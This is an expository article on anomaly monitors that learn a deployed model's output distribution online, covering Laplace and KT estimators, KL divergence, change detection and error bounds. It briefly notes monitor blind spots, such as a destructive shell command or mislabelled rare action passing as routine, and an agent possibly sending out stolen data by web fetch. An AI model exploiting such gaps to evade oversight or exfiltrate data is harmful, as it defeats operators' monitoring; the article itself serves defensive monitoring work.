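# Learning a Deployed Model's Output Distribution Online to Detect Anomalies

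## How an output monitor works

An output monitor is a program that reads a deployed AI model's outputs one after another, estimates how often each kind of output normally occurs, and raises an alarm when the outputs depart from that estimate. The model might be a chatbot, a diagnostic classifier in a hospital, or an agent, which is a language model that acts by calling tools such as a terminal or a web browser. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the first algorithms for detecting such departures to industrial quality control, which took up this statistical problem in the 1920s and 1930s.

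A monitor's baseline is the distribution of outputs it treats as normal. If the correct baseline and the distribution the outputs might change to are both known in advance, the best way to detect the change is a solved problem, at least for independent outputs. With language models they rarely are, so the monitor has to estimate the baseline from the same stream it is checking, which causes most of the difficulties.

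### A ten-class example

Suppose a company runs a coding agent, and a monitor sorts each of the agent's tool calls into one of k = 10 output classes. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, counted 1,996,558 tool calls from coding sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. The baseline frequencies p below are based on those counts, with some categories merged and the values rounded. The last column, q, gives hypothetical frequencies for an agent that has started to use the network four times as often, in place of some ordinary shell commands.

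| Output class | Baseline p | Surprisal, −ln p | After a change, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| General shell command | 0.280 | 1.27 | 0.220 |
| Editing or writing a file | 0.160 | 1.83 | 0.160 |
| Reading a file | 0.150 | 1.90 | 0.150 |
| Version control | 0.100 | 2.30 | 0.100 |
| Other tools | 0.090 | 2.41 | 0.090 |
| Searching files | 0.080 | 2.53 | 0.080 |
| Building or running code | 0.060 | 2.81 | 0.060 |
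| Managing tasks and sub-agents | 0.060 | 2.81 | 0.060 |
| Network command | 0.015 | 4.20 | 0.060 |
| Web fetch or web search | 0.005 | 5.30 | 0.020 |

The top five classes account for 78% of all outputs and the bottom two for 2%, though a security team would probably care most about the bottom two.

### One cycle of the monitor

When an output arrives, software first decides which class it belongs to, and it can make mistakes. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, wrote a rule-based parser that sorts tool calls into ten categories (not quite the ten above) and ran it on 143,209 recorded agent runs. They then checked it on a sample of 500 actions against the consensus of six language models. The parser agreed with the consensus on 82.4% of the primary labels, so about one label in six was wrong, or at least disputable. Consistent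 errors do less damage because they are also in the baseline. But if the parser puts a rare kind of action in a common class, the monitor cannot detect that action.

A monitor can also track something other than classes. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes a more general setup in which each completed interaction yields a score, such as a measure of reliability or safety, and an alarm goes off the first time some statistic of the scores so far exceeds a threshold. The advantage of classes is that their probabilities can be estimated mostly by counting.

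Next, the monitor looks up the probability it had assigned to this class before the output arrived. Suppose the monitor has recorded 999 outputs, none of them a web fetch, and the thousandth is a web fetch. Raw frequencies would give it probability zero, so the monitor uses an estimator such as the Laplace estimator, which adds 1 to every count and gives 1/1009. If the monitor had counted the new output first, the probability would have been 2/1010, nearly twice as large, and the output would have looked less unusual than it was.

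Monitors usually make the comparison on a logarithmic scale. The surprisal of an output is minus the logarithm of the probability that the monitor gave it. Under the baseline in the table, a web fetch has a surprisal of −ln 0.005 = 5.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), against 1.27 nats for a shell command. Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, use this quantity to define an anomaly. They calculate the probability, under the model of normal behaviour, of a surprisal at least as large as the one observed, and flag the observation if that probability is no greater than a chosen level α. For a web fetch this probability is 0.005. For a network command it is 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.02, which includes web fetches because their surprisal is higher. At α = 0.01 the monitor flags only web fetches.

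Finally, the monitor adds one to the count of the observed class, recomputes its estimate, and waits for the next output. *Sequential anomaly detection in the presence of noise and limited feedback* (2009) describes a version of this loop that also adjusts the threshold in response to feedback on the observations. The method allows for this feedback to be missing much of the time.

### Learning the baseline after deployment

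Measuring the baseline during testing and shipping it with the monitor would be simpler, but it works only if test inputs resemble real ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this condition distributional validity and lists it among the minimum requirements for any evaluation. There are good reasons to doubt that this condition holds for language models.

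Real prompts keep changing. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) took a public collection of a million queries to OpenAI's models and compared prompts across 192 settings that differed in time, user group or region. MAUVE, a measure of overlap between two bodies of text on which values near 0 indicate a large shift, averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and only 0.05 between regions. For coding agents, the mix of outputs apparently changes with the prompts, though in principle it could stay the same. Baumann and colleagues found that edits to existing files made up 19% of tool calls when the user had asked for code, compared with 14% overall.

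The baseline also depends on the software around the model. Badertdinov and Golubev ran Claude Opus 4.8 at the same reasoning effort on the same 110 tasks, once in a generic harness (the program that passes the model's tool calls to the computer) and once in Anthropic's Claude Code. Inspecting the state of the workspace made up 3.9% of actions in the generic harness and 1.3% in Claude Code. For that class of action, a baseline from one harness would be off by a factor of three in the other, even though the model is the same. The table above is a reasonable example, but its numbers come from early adopters of one logging tool and would also make a poor baseline for anyone else's agent.

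A company that rents a model from a provider can see its responses, but typically not its weights or internal activations. For this reason, Xie recommends that statistical monitoring start from the observable record and treat internal signals as an optional refinement. Often nobody can tell in time whether an individual output was correct. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) explain in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* that the available check in that case is to compare the current distribution of outputs with a reference distribution from an earlier period.

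### Assumptions about the stream

Past outputs help predict future ones only under some assumption about how the two are related. The strongest common assumption is that outputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same fixed distribution regardless of what came before. In the example, a file read followed by an edit would then have probability 0.15 × 0.16 = 0.024, as would an edit followed by a read.

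Exchangeability asks for less. It requires only that a sequence have the same joint probability in every order. Imagine that the agent has been assigned at random to one of two customers, and the monitor doesn't know which. The first customer's work never needs the web. The second customer's work needs it in 1% of outputs. Before any output arrives, the chance of a web fetch at any given step is 0.005, just as in the table. But once one fetch has occurred, the agent must be working for the second customer, and the chance that the next output is a fetch doubles to 0.01. The order of the outputs carries no information, so the stream is exchangeable, and yet the outputs are not independent. (Every i.i.d. stream is exchangeable; this example shows that the converse fails.)

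Much of the classical theory assumes that outputs are i.i.d. Real agents violate even the weaker assumption of exchangeability, because they tend to read and search before they edit. Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models in general.

### A single odd output, or a lasting change

A monitor might look for a single output that doesn't fit, such as a network connection from an agent that has never made one, or for a lasting change in the distribution. After a model update, for example, each output may be ordinary by itself while the proportions of different kinds of output have changed. Guan and colleagues make the same distinction for the inputs of medical AI systems, where one anomalous input can cause a sudden failure and drift in the distribution tends to degrade performance gradually.

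For an odd output, the evidence is all in that output. For a lasting change it is spread thinly over many outputs, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how thinly. If outputs come from q and the monitor still predicts with p, the divergence is

D(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

with the sum running over the k classes. It is the average extra log-loss, or extra surprisal, that the monitor pays per output for using the wrong distribution. In the example, seven classes have the same probability before and after the change and contribute nothing. The other three give

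0.22 ln(0.22/0.28) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.015) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.005) ≈ −0.053 + 0.083 + 0.028 = 0.058 nats.

This number can also be read as evidence per output. A network command is four times as probable under q as under p, so each one adds ln 4 = 1.39 nats of evidence for a change, while each shell command subtracts 0.24. The average per output is negative before the change (−0.040 in this example) and positive after it (+0.058). In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) identify this switch of sign as the property that detection algorithms rely on.

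An alarm rule's average run length is the expected number of outputs before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Its detection delay is the number of outputs between a change and the alarm. Under the i.i.d. baseline, the rule that flags every web fetch has an average run length of 1/0.005 = 200 outputs, which for a busy agent could mean a false alarm every hour. After the change to q, a web fetch occurs once in 50 outputs on average, so the mean delay is 50 outputs.

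Suppose the operator can tolerate only one false alarm in 10,000 outputs. A rule that tests each output separately cannot meet this limit just by raising an alarm only on the rarest class, because that class already occurs once in 200 outputs. It could meet the limit by ignoring 49 out of every 50 web fetches at random, but its mean delay would then rise to 2,500 outputs. A rule that adds up evidence across outputs can have a much shorter delay. Halme and Koivunen give the best achievable delay, for long run lengths, as roughly the logarithm of the run length divided by the KL divergence, which here is 9.21/0.058, or about 160 outputs. This figure assumes that p and q are both known exactly, which is not the case for a monitor with a learned baseline. Halme and Koivunen trace the first approach to Walter Shewhart, whose charts raise an alarm when the latest observation falls outside fixed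 limits, and the second to E. S. Page, who proposed cumulative sums of past observations.

Whatever the rule, a lower threshold shortens the delay and brings more false alarms. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated stream whose average moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a shift too small to see by eye against noise with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 2, the cumulative-sum alarm came 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would have gone off at observation 112, long before there was anything to find. (This is a single simulated run, so 60 is an illustration of a delay and not an estimate of the average one.)

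### Unusual and harmful outputs

An anomaly here is a statistical departure and need not be harmful. *When lookout sees crackle* (2026) notes that no definition of an anomaly is broadly accepted, and cites two classic ones, neither of which mentions harm. Hawkins (1980) described an observation so different from the others that it arouses suspicion of a different mechanism, and Barnett and Lewis (1978) described one that appears inconsistent with the rest of the data. An agent that makes a web fetch with a surprisal of 5.30 nats may be trying to send out stolen data, or it may be looking up a library's documentation.

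Harmless departures can also persist. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had correct answers that changed over time. A control chart with limits fixed during an early period later signaled repeatedly, even though the agents were keeping their answers up to date, as their designers intended.

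Other monitors try to detect harm directly. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) labels safe output sequences 1 and unsafe ones 0, and its monitor tries to identify unsafe sequences as early as possible while the model is still producing them. Building such a monitor requires knowledge of what counts as unsafe. A frequency-based monitor doesn't need that knowledge, so it can react to behaviour that nobody thought to label, but it can also miss harm that looks routine. If the agent deletes a customer's database with a general shell command, the monitor in the example records an output from its most common class, with a surprisal of 1.27 nats.

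## The Laplace estimator and how fast it converges

### Why raw frequencies fail

The simplest estimate of a class's probability is its share of the outputs so far, Nᵢ/n, where Nᵢ of the n outputs are in class i. In the ten-class example, a web fetch has a true probability of 0.005, so the chance that none occurs among the first 100 outputs is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. If none occurs, the estimate for web fetches is zero. The divergence D(p‖p̂) then contains the term 0.005 ln(0.005/0), which makes the whole divergence infinite, however good the other nine estimates are.

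The expected KL divergence of raw frequencies is infinite at every sample size n. After 1,000 outputs, the chance of having seen no web fetch is down to 0.7%, but an average that includes a 0.7% chance of infinity is still infinite. Nor does any sample size make a missing class unlikely for all baselines at once. As van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025) point out in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, a class can always be rare enough to go missing from a sample of that size. In a running monitor, the first web fetch would have infinite surprisal, and any running total of surprisals would then stay infinite.

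Raw frequencies do much better under other measures of error. Canonne, Sun and Suresh (2023), in *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence*, note that these frequencies converge well under measures such as the sum of the absolute differences between pᵢ and p̂ᵢ, or the reversed divergence D(p̂‖p). But a monitor can't switch to one of these, because it scores outputs that come from p with probabilities taken from p̂, which raises its average log loss by D(p‖p̂) compared with using p itself.

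The trouble goes away once every class has plenty of observations. For small errors the divergence is close to a weighted sum of squares,

D(p‖p̂) ≈ ½ Σ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ,

and for i.i.d. outputs the expected square of p̂ᵢ − pᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. The pᵢ cancel, which leaves ½ Σ (1 − pᵢ)/n = (k − 1)/(2n). Each free parameter costs half a nat divided by n, and there are k − 1 of them because the k probabilities must sum to 1. Mourtada (2026), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, states the limit more exactly: for a fixed baseline with no zero probabilities, 2n times the divergence converges to a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is k − 1. This makes (k − 1)/(2n) a natural standard for other estimators. The question is how close an estimator can come to it for every baseline, at a finite n, without ever giving an infinite answer.

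### Laplace's rule

Ryabko recounts in *Compression-based methods for nonparametric density estimation, on-line prediction, regression and classification* that Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if it has risen every day in history. This is an extreme case of the problem of the unseen class, because one of the two classes of day, a day without a sunrise, has never occurred.

His solution treats the unknown probabilities as random. Before any output arrives, every possible list of k probabilities is equally likely (this is the uniform prior). If the probabilities were p₁, …, p_k, a particular sequence with counts N₁, …, N_k would have probability p₁ to the power N₁, times p₂ to the power N₂, and so on. The average of this product over the uniform prior is a standard integral:

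P(sequence) = (k − 1)! · N₁! N₂! ⋯ N_k! / (n + k − 1)!

Now let one more output arrive, in class i. In the numerator Nᵢ! becomes (Nᵢ + 1)!, and the denominator becomes (n + k)!. The longer sequence is therefore (Nᵢ + 1)/(n + k) times as probable as the shorter one, and this ratio is by definition the conditional probability that the next output is in class i. That gives the Laplace estimator,

p̂ᵢ = (Nᵢ + 1) / (n + k).

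After 1,000 sunrises and no failures, the Laplace estimate of the probability of another sunrise is 1001/1002. Ryabko works through a more balanced example, the sequence 01010. It has three zeros and two ones, so the estimated probability that the next symbol is a zero is 4/7, and that it is a one, 3/7.

The estimate is the raw frequency of each class after adding one imaginary output per class to the monitor's counts. An operator can use it without believing the uniform prior, which implausibly treats a coding agent as equally likely to spend 90% of its calls on web fetches or on reading files. The prior serves only to derive the formula, and the error bounds below hold for every baseline, however implausible.

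### Adding a different constant

Nothing forces the imaginary count to be 1. The add-constant estimators have the form

p̂ᵢ = (Nᵢ + c) / (n + kc)

for some fixed c > 0. One can also write this as a weighted average of the raw frequency Nᵢ/n, with weight n/(n + kc), and the uniform value 1/k, with weight kc/(n + kc). A larger c pulls harder towards the uniform distribution, and the pull fades as n grows.

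These estimators also have a Bayesian derivation. If the prior density is proportional to the product of the pᵢ, each raised to the power c − 1, the same integral produces c where the uniform prior produced 1. Krichevsky and Trofimov proposed c = 1/2 in 1981. With this value, the density rises without limit as any class's probability approaches zero, so the prior favours baselines in which some classes hardly ever occur. The resulting KT estimator sets aside less probability for classes it hasn't seen.

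The difference matters most early on. Take the coding agent after 100 outputs, of which 28 were general shell commands and none was a web fetch:

| Estimator | Shell command (28 seen) | Web fetch (0 seen) | Surprisal of a web fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frequencies | 0.280 | 0 | infinite |
| KT, (Nᵢ + ½)/(n + 5) | 0.271 | 0.0048 | 5.35 |
| Laplace, (Nᵢ + 1)/(n + 10) | 0.264 | 0.0091 | 4.70 |
| True baseline | 0.280 | 0.005 | 5.30 |

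The KT estimate for web fetches is almost exactly the true value here, but this is luck. If the true probability had been 0.01, the Laplace estimate would have been closer. For classes with dozens of observations, the choice of constant hardly matters.

### Expected error after n outputs

For i.i.d. outputs and any baseline at all, the expected KL divergence of the Laplace estimator is at most

ln(1 + (k − 1)/(n + 1)),

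which is slightly less than (k − 1)/n. The simpler form, as van der Hoeven and colleagues note, goes back to Catoni (1997), and Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, gave another proof. A short argument from exchangeability is enough to get the bound, and it also explains the factor of two between (k − 1)/n and the standard of (k − 1)/(2n).

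Let the monitor see n outputs and then predict output n + 1. Write Mⱼ for the count of class j among all n + 1 outputs, the new one included. If the new output is in class j, the Laplace estimator had given it probability Mⱼ/(n + k), because adding 1 to the old count comes to the same thing as counting the new output. And since the outputs are i.i.d., each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have come last. So, given the counts, the new output is in class j with probability Mⱼ/(n + 1). The expected divergence is the average of ln(pⱼ/p̂ⱼ) over the new output, and working it out gives an exact identity:

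E D(p‖p̂) = ln((n + k)/(n + 1)) − E D(r‖p),

where r stands for the raw frequencies Mⱼ/(n + 1). A divergence is never negative, so the first term alone is an upper bound, and it is the bound stated above.

The second term accounts for the factor of two. If every class has many observations, the approximation by squares also applies to D(r‖p), which is then about (k − 1)/(2n). Subtracting this from (k − 1)/n leaves (k − 1)/(2n), so the Laplace estimator meets the standard on such baselines. If the stream is constant, as when an agent only reads files, the raw frequencies are exactly right and the second term is zero. The Laplace estimator then loses the full (k − 1)/n, because it still assigns probability 1/(n + k) to each of the k − 1 classes that never occur. The KT estimator assigns them about half as much and loses only about (k − 1)/(2n).

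The bound is therefore the true worst case for this estimator. Braess, Forster and colleagues (2002) proved this for three or more classes in *How to Achieve Minimax Expected Kullback-Leibler Distance from an Unknown Finite Distribution*, extending an earlier result by Forster and Warmuth for two classes.

Other estimators can do better in the worst case, but only by that factor of two. Braess and Sauer (2004), in *Bernstein polynomials and learning theory*, found a rule whose worst-case expected divergence is (k − 1)/(2n) to first order, and no rule can have a smaller leading term. For two classes, this optimality follows from a 1972 result by Thomas Cover. Braess and Sauer's rule adds an amount to each class's count that depends on how often the class has occurred, and some such refinement is necessary. Krichevskiy (1998), in *Laplace's law of succession and universal encoding*, had shown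 that adding one half is not asymptotically optimal for predicting the next symbol, and that the best constant to add is 0.50922…. Adding one half falls short for classes that have occurred only a few times, where the error is a percent or two above the optimum, which is too small a difference to matter for a monitor.

For k = 10 the numbers, in nats per output, are as follows. The last column applies the identity to the coding agent's baseline.

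| Outputs seen, n | Laplace, worst case | Best possible worst case, to first order | Laplace, coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.085 | 0.045 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 0.0090 | 0.0045 | 0.0044 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.00045 | 0.00045 |

Ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about ten. For comparison, the agent that quadrupled its network use moved 0.058 nats away from its baseline. After 100 outputs the monitor's worst-case error is larger than that, and even on the agent's actual baseline the expected error is two-thirds of it. By 1,000 outputs the worst case is less than a sixth of the change. (These are averages over possible streams, and an unlucky stream can do considerably worse.)

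At this rate, a monitor with 20 classes needs roughly twice as many outputs as one with 10 to reach the same error. The Laplace estimator becomes unreasonable when the list of classes is very long. Suppose an agent has access to 1,000 tools, each treated as a class, but only ever uses ten. After 1,000 outputs, the estimator still gives each of the 990 unused tools a probability of 1/2000, or 49.5% in total. Mourtada proposes setting the constant added to each count to the number of distinct classes seen so far divided by k. Here that is 10/1,000 = 0.01, which reduces the total for unused tools to about 1%. Under this rule, his bound on the expected error depends mainly on how many classes are common enough to appear in a sample of size n, and only logarithmically on the length of the full list.

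### Total regret

The table shows the error at one moment. A monitor that predicts each output as it learns also accumulates losses, which are usually measured by regret. Regret is the predictor's total log-loss minus that of the best fixed distribution chosen in hindsight.

The product of a predictor's successive probabilities is the probability it assigns to the whole sequence, so the total log-loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. In Ryabko's example, the Laplace predictor gives the four symbols of the sequence 0101 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5, and their product is 1/30. The averaged formula above gives the same value for k = 2 and counts of 2 and 2, since 1! · 2! · 2!/5! = 4/120.

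The best fixed distribution in hindsight is simply the final raw frequencies, and it gives the sequence a probability equal to the product of the factors Nᵢ/n, each raised to the power Nᵢ. Regret is then the logarithm of a ratio of two joint probabilities, as Mourtada and Gaïffas put it:

regret = ln [ P(sequence under the best fixed distribution) / P(sequence under the predictor) ].

We can bound this ratio for Laplace by counting. There are C(n + k − 1, k − 1) possible lists of counts that sum to n, where C(a, b) is the binomial coefficient "a choose b". For a given list, the symbols can be arranged in n!/(N₁! ⋯ N_k!) orders. The averaged formula equals 1 divided by the product of these two numbers. For 0101 there are 5 possible lists of counts (from zero ones to four) and 6 orders with two of each symbol, which gives 1/30 again. The Laplace predictor therefore gives each sequence the same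 probability as choosing a list of counts uniformly at random and then choosing one of its orders uniformly at random.

A fixed distribution also gives all orders of the same counts equal probability. Those probabilities add up to at most 1, so each is at most 1 divided by the number of orders. When we divide by the Laplace probability, the number of orders cancels and only the number of lists remains:

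regret of Laplace ≤ ln C(n + k − 1, k − 1).

A constant stream attains the bound because its observations can be arranged in only one order. For k = 10 and n = 1,000, there are about 3 × 10²¹ possible lists of counts, and the logarithm of that number is 49.4 nats.

Summing the per-output losses gives the same number. On a constant stream, the predictor loses ln((i + k)/(i + 1)) nats on the output that follows the first i, and the sum of these terms from i = 0 to n − 1 is exactly ln C(n + k − 1, k − 1). Most of the 49 nats are lost early, with 29 on the first 100 outputs and 20 on the next 900. The following 9,000 outputs add another 21.

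This is also why regret divided by n overstates the monitor's current error. At n = 1,000 the average regret per output is 0.049 nats, more than five times the 0.0090 in the table, because it includes the early outputs, which the monitor predicted from almost no data. Mourtada and Gaïffas make the same criticism of a common statistical technique that averages the successive predictions and turns a regret bound into a bound on the error of their average. The resulting bound is of order (k log n)/n, but the correct order is k/n.

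For the KT estimator Ryabko writes the product of predictions in terms of the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Its worst-case regret is

((k − 1)/2) ln n + a constant that depends on k,

and a constant stream is again the worst case. At k = 10 the constant is about −2.6.

| Outputs seen, n | Laplace, worst-case regret | KT, worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.1 | 18.2 |
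| 1,000 | 49.4 | 28.5 |
| 10,000 | 70.1 | 38.8 |

Laplace's regret grows as (k − 1) ln n nats, and KT's grows half as fast. No predictor can improve on KT's leading term in the worst case. Van der Hoeven and colleagues give the best achievable worst-case regret as ((k − 1)/2) ln n plus a bounded amount, and credit the result to Krichevsky and Trofimov for two classes and to Xie and Barron (1997) for any number. Adding one half is therefore optimal to leading order for total regret, although Krichevskiy showed that it is very slightly suboptimal for predicting the next symbol.

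Laplace has lower regret than KT on some streams. If the coding agent's 1,000 outputs matched its baseline exactly (280 shell commands, and so on down to 5 web fetches), Laplace's regret would be 23.7 nats and KT's would be 25.4. KT protects against high regret on streams in which most classes never occur, and it adds little regret on other streams. It is probably the better choice for an operator who has listed classes that the agent may never use.

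### Regret as code length

Much of this theory comes from data compression. A code turns each sequence of outputs into a string of bits from which the sequence can be recovered. Ryabko explains that codes and probability assignments are nearly interchangeable. Any probability assignment yields a code that uses about −log₂ p bits for a sequence of probability p. Conversely, any uniquely decodable code defines a probability assignment that gives a sequence encoded in L bits a probability proportional to 2^(−L).

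Regret is thus the number of extra bits an adaptive code uses because it has to learn the frequencies as it goes. Under the table's baseline, the coding agent's outputs have an average surprisal of 2.01 nats, so a code built for the true probabilities encodes a log of 1,000 outputs in about 2,900 bits. Worst-case regret is 49.4 nats (71 bits) for Laplace and 28.5 nats (41 bits) for KT, so learning ten frequencies from scratch adds at most about 2.5% to the length of the encoded log with Laplace and 1.4% with KT.

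The expected divergence has the same interpretation for a single symbol. In Braess and Sauer's problem, someone has a sample of n letters and must choose code lengths for the alphabet before encoding the next letter. D(p‖p̂) is the expected excess length.

The correspondence also suggests using an ordinary file compressor as a probability estimator, since it can pick up regularities that the class counts miss, such as a habit of searching before editing. Ryabko proves that estimates from any universal code (one that asymptotically compresses every stationary ergodic source as far as possible) converge in a per-symbol sense, and reports experiments in which practical compression methods gave reasonably precise estimates.

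### Guarantees for every sequence, and convergence to p

The expected-error bounds assume i.i.d. outputs, but the regret bounds hold for every sequence of outputs, including one that an adversary has arranged, because the counting argument does not depend on a true distribution. Lomnitz and Feder (2013), in *A Universal Probability Assignment for Prediction of Individual Sequences*, take this as a partial answer to the old philosophical question of why anyone should use past frequencies to predict the future without first assuming that the future resembles the past.

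However, the guarantee depends on log-loss. Suppose the monitor instead had to predict a single class and incurred a loss of 1 for each mistake. With two classes, an adversary could always choose the other class. Any deterministic rule would be wrong every time, while the best fixed guess would be wrong at most half the time. Lomnitz and Feder avoid this problem by adding small random amounts to the counts before normalising them, which gives low regret for any bounded loss as well as for log-loss.

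More importantly for a monitor, low regret doesn't mean that the estimate describes the stream. For example, with two classes, reads and edits, an agent might make 500 reads followed by 500 edits. The total log-loss of the Laplace predictor depends only on the final counts, so its regret is 3.2 nats whether the outputs come in this order or are mixed at random. Just before the switch, the estimated probability of an edit is 1/502, and after 500 consecutive edits it has risen only to one half. The regret is still small because it is measured against the best fixed distribution, which for this stream is half reads and half edits and describes neither part.

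The estimate p̂ can converge to p only if there is a fixed p. I.i.d. outputs have one, and Ryabko notes that the error of the Laplace predictor then goes to zero with probability 1, as well as on average. If the outputs are only exchangeable, the guarantee is slightly weaker. In the earlier example of an agent with two possible customers, the estimated probability of a web fetch converges to 0 or 0.01, depending on the customer, and not to 0.005, which was the correct probability before the first output. This is arguably better for a monitor, because future outputs will follow the customer's own rate.

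A source is stationary and ergodic if, roughly, its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time and its long-run averages settle down. Ryabko had proved that no predictor's estimates of the probability of the next output, given everything so far, converge for all such sources, because for any predictor there is one on which its error exceeds some fixed amount infinitely often. Convergence on average over time is still possible, and Ryabko constructs a predictor that achieves it by mixing KT estimators that keep separate counts for each recent history of outputs, with histories of every length. For a Markov chain of known order, a single such estimator is enough, though it has many more probabilities to learn.

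## Errors on rare and unseen outputs

### An unlucky sample

The expected errors in the last section are averages, but a monitor learns from only one stream, which may by chance contain too few outputs from some class.

Suppose a class has a true probability of 0.001. The chance that it is absent from 1,000 i.i.d. outputs is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is absent, raw frequencies give it probability zero. With ten classes, the KT estimator gives it about half its true probability, and the Laplace estimator gives it 1/1010, which is almost exactly right.

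Rarer kinds do. The coding agent makes a web fetch with probability 0.005, so the monitor should see about five in 1,000 outputs, but there is a 0.7% chance that it sees none. The Laplace estimate is still 1/1010, now only a fifth of the true value. To measure the damage, we can split the KL divergence into one non-negative piece per class,

pᵢ ln(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ) − pᵢ + p̂ᵢ,

which adds up to the usual formula because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. For the missing web fetches this piece is 0.0041 nats. The average error of the whole estimate at this point is 0.0044, so one unlucky class roughly doubles it.

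Overestimates are less of a problem. The monitor would have to see 14 web fetches instead of the expected five to lose as much by overestimating them, and the chance of seeing 14 or more is about 0.07%, a tenth of the chance of seeing none.

Mourtada shows that this holds in general. For an estimator that adds a constant c to every count, he bounds the error by a sum of three terms. The first is a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance between the raw frequencies and the baseline, which compares square roots of probabilities and so stays finite when a class is missing. The second, 7ck/n, covers the bias from smoothing. The third is a sum over classes that occurred at most a quarter as often as expected. The Hellinger distance is as small as one could hope even in unlucky samples, and the smoothing bias doesn't depend on the sample, so the large errors in unlucky samples come from the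 badly underestimated classes.

### Bounds that hold with high probability

An operator would like a bound on the error that holds for every baseline with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. By the chi-squared limit in the last section, for a fixed baseline and very large n, the error of raw frequencies exceeds (k + 2 ln(1/δ))/n with probability at most δ. The ideal is therefore a bound of order (k + ln(1/δ))/n. Because the number of classes k and the confidence term ln(1/δ) are added rather than multiplied, requiring more confidence increases this bound only slightly.

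Markov's inequality gives the quickest bound. A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ, and the Laplace estimator's mean error is below k/n, so its error is at most k/(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For k = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 1%, this bound is 1 nat, or 17 times the 0.058-nat shift in the agent's output distribution when it quadrupled its network use. For δ = one in a million, the bound is 10,000 nats, which is useless because the error can't exceed ln 1010 = 6.9 nats, given that the estimator never assigns any class a probability below 1/(n + k).

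Canonne and colleagues separate the average error from the fluctuation around it. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the Laplace estimator's error exceeds its own mean by at most

6 √(k ln⁵(4k/δ)) / n + 311/n + 160k/n^(3/2).

The usual way to prove such a result fails here because it requires that no single output can change the error by much. If two classes are equally likely and all n outputs fall in the first, moving one output to the second changes the divergence by about ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats, however large n is. Because such a stream is extremely unlikely, the proof can cap each class's piece of the divergence at 36 ln²(4k/δ)/n, a level that all the pieces stay below with high probability.

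The factor √k in this bound is about right. For k equally likely classes and n ≥ 10k, Canonne and colleagues prove that the variance of the error is at least k/(32n²), and in their simulations the standard deviation was close to √(k/2)/n. With ten classes and 1,000 outputs that is 0.0022 nats, so the error typically fluctuates by about half its mean. However, the bound raises ln(1/δ) to the power 5/2, while the ideal power is 1. The bound therefore has the ideal order only when ln(1/δ) is at most about k^(1/5). With ten classes, this excludes nearly every δ of interest.

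Mourtada then settled what the Laplace estimator can achieve, up to constant factors. For n ≥ 12 and δ between e^(−n/6) and e^(−2), its error is below

110,000 · (k + ln(1/δ) ln ln(1/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The k/n part matches the ideal. The part that depends on confidence is too large by a factor of ln ln(1/δ), which grows very slowly and is only 2.6 when δ is one in a million.

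A single unseen class can produce the ln ln(1/δ) factor. A class with probability ln(1/δ)/n goes unseen with probability about δ, and the Laplace estimator then gives it roughly 1/n, which is too small by a factor of ln(1/δ). The class therefore adds about (ln(1/δ)/n) · ln ln(1/δ) to the error. Mourtada proves that, for large k and small δ, the same ln ln(1/δ) factor affects every estimator that, on every baseline, has a positive probability of an error of order k/n. Such an estimator must stay close to the raw frequencies to be that accurate in ordinary samples, so it underestimates the same classes.

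The χ²-divergence penalises the missing class even more heavily. Louati (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions with high probability under χ²-divergence*, studies this measure, which is the sum of (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²/p̂ᵢ and equals the average of pᵢ/p̂ᵢ over new outputs, minus 1. It is more relevant for a monitor that uses these ratios directly instead of their logarithms. The same unseen class adds about ln²(1/δ)/n to this error, a term that Louati also finds in the best possible bound for the Laplace estimator.

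### Smoothing tuned to the required confidence

A monitor that needs very high confidence can add more than 1 to each count. Mourtada's choice is

c = max{1, ln(1/δ)/k},

and with probability at least 1 − 4δ it keeps the error below 110,000 · (k + ln k · ln(1/δ))/n. The factor ln ln(1/δ) has become ln k, which no longer grows as the operator demands more confidence.

The effect is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose a monitor records only whether a chatbot answers or refuses, and the operator sets δ to one in a million, which makes c = 6.9. If the true probability of a refusal is 0.0137, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 outputs is one in a million. When that happens, the Laplace estimator's error is 0.023 nats and the tuned estimator's is 0.0027. The tuned estimator is less accurate on ordinary samples, however. If the true probability of a refusal is zero, its error is 0.0068 nats,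 about seven times the Laplace estimator's 0.0010.

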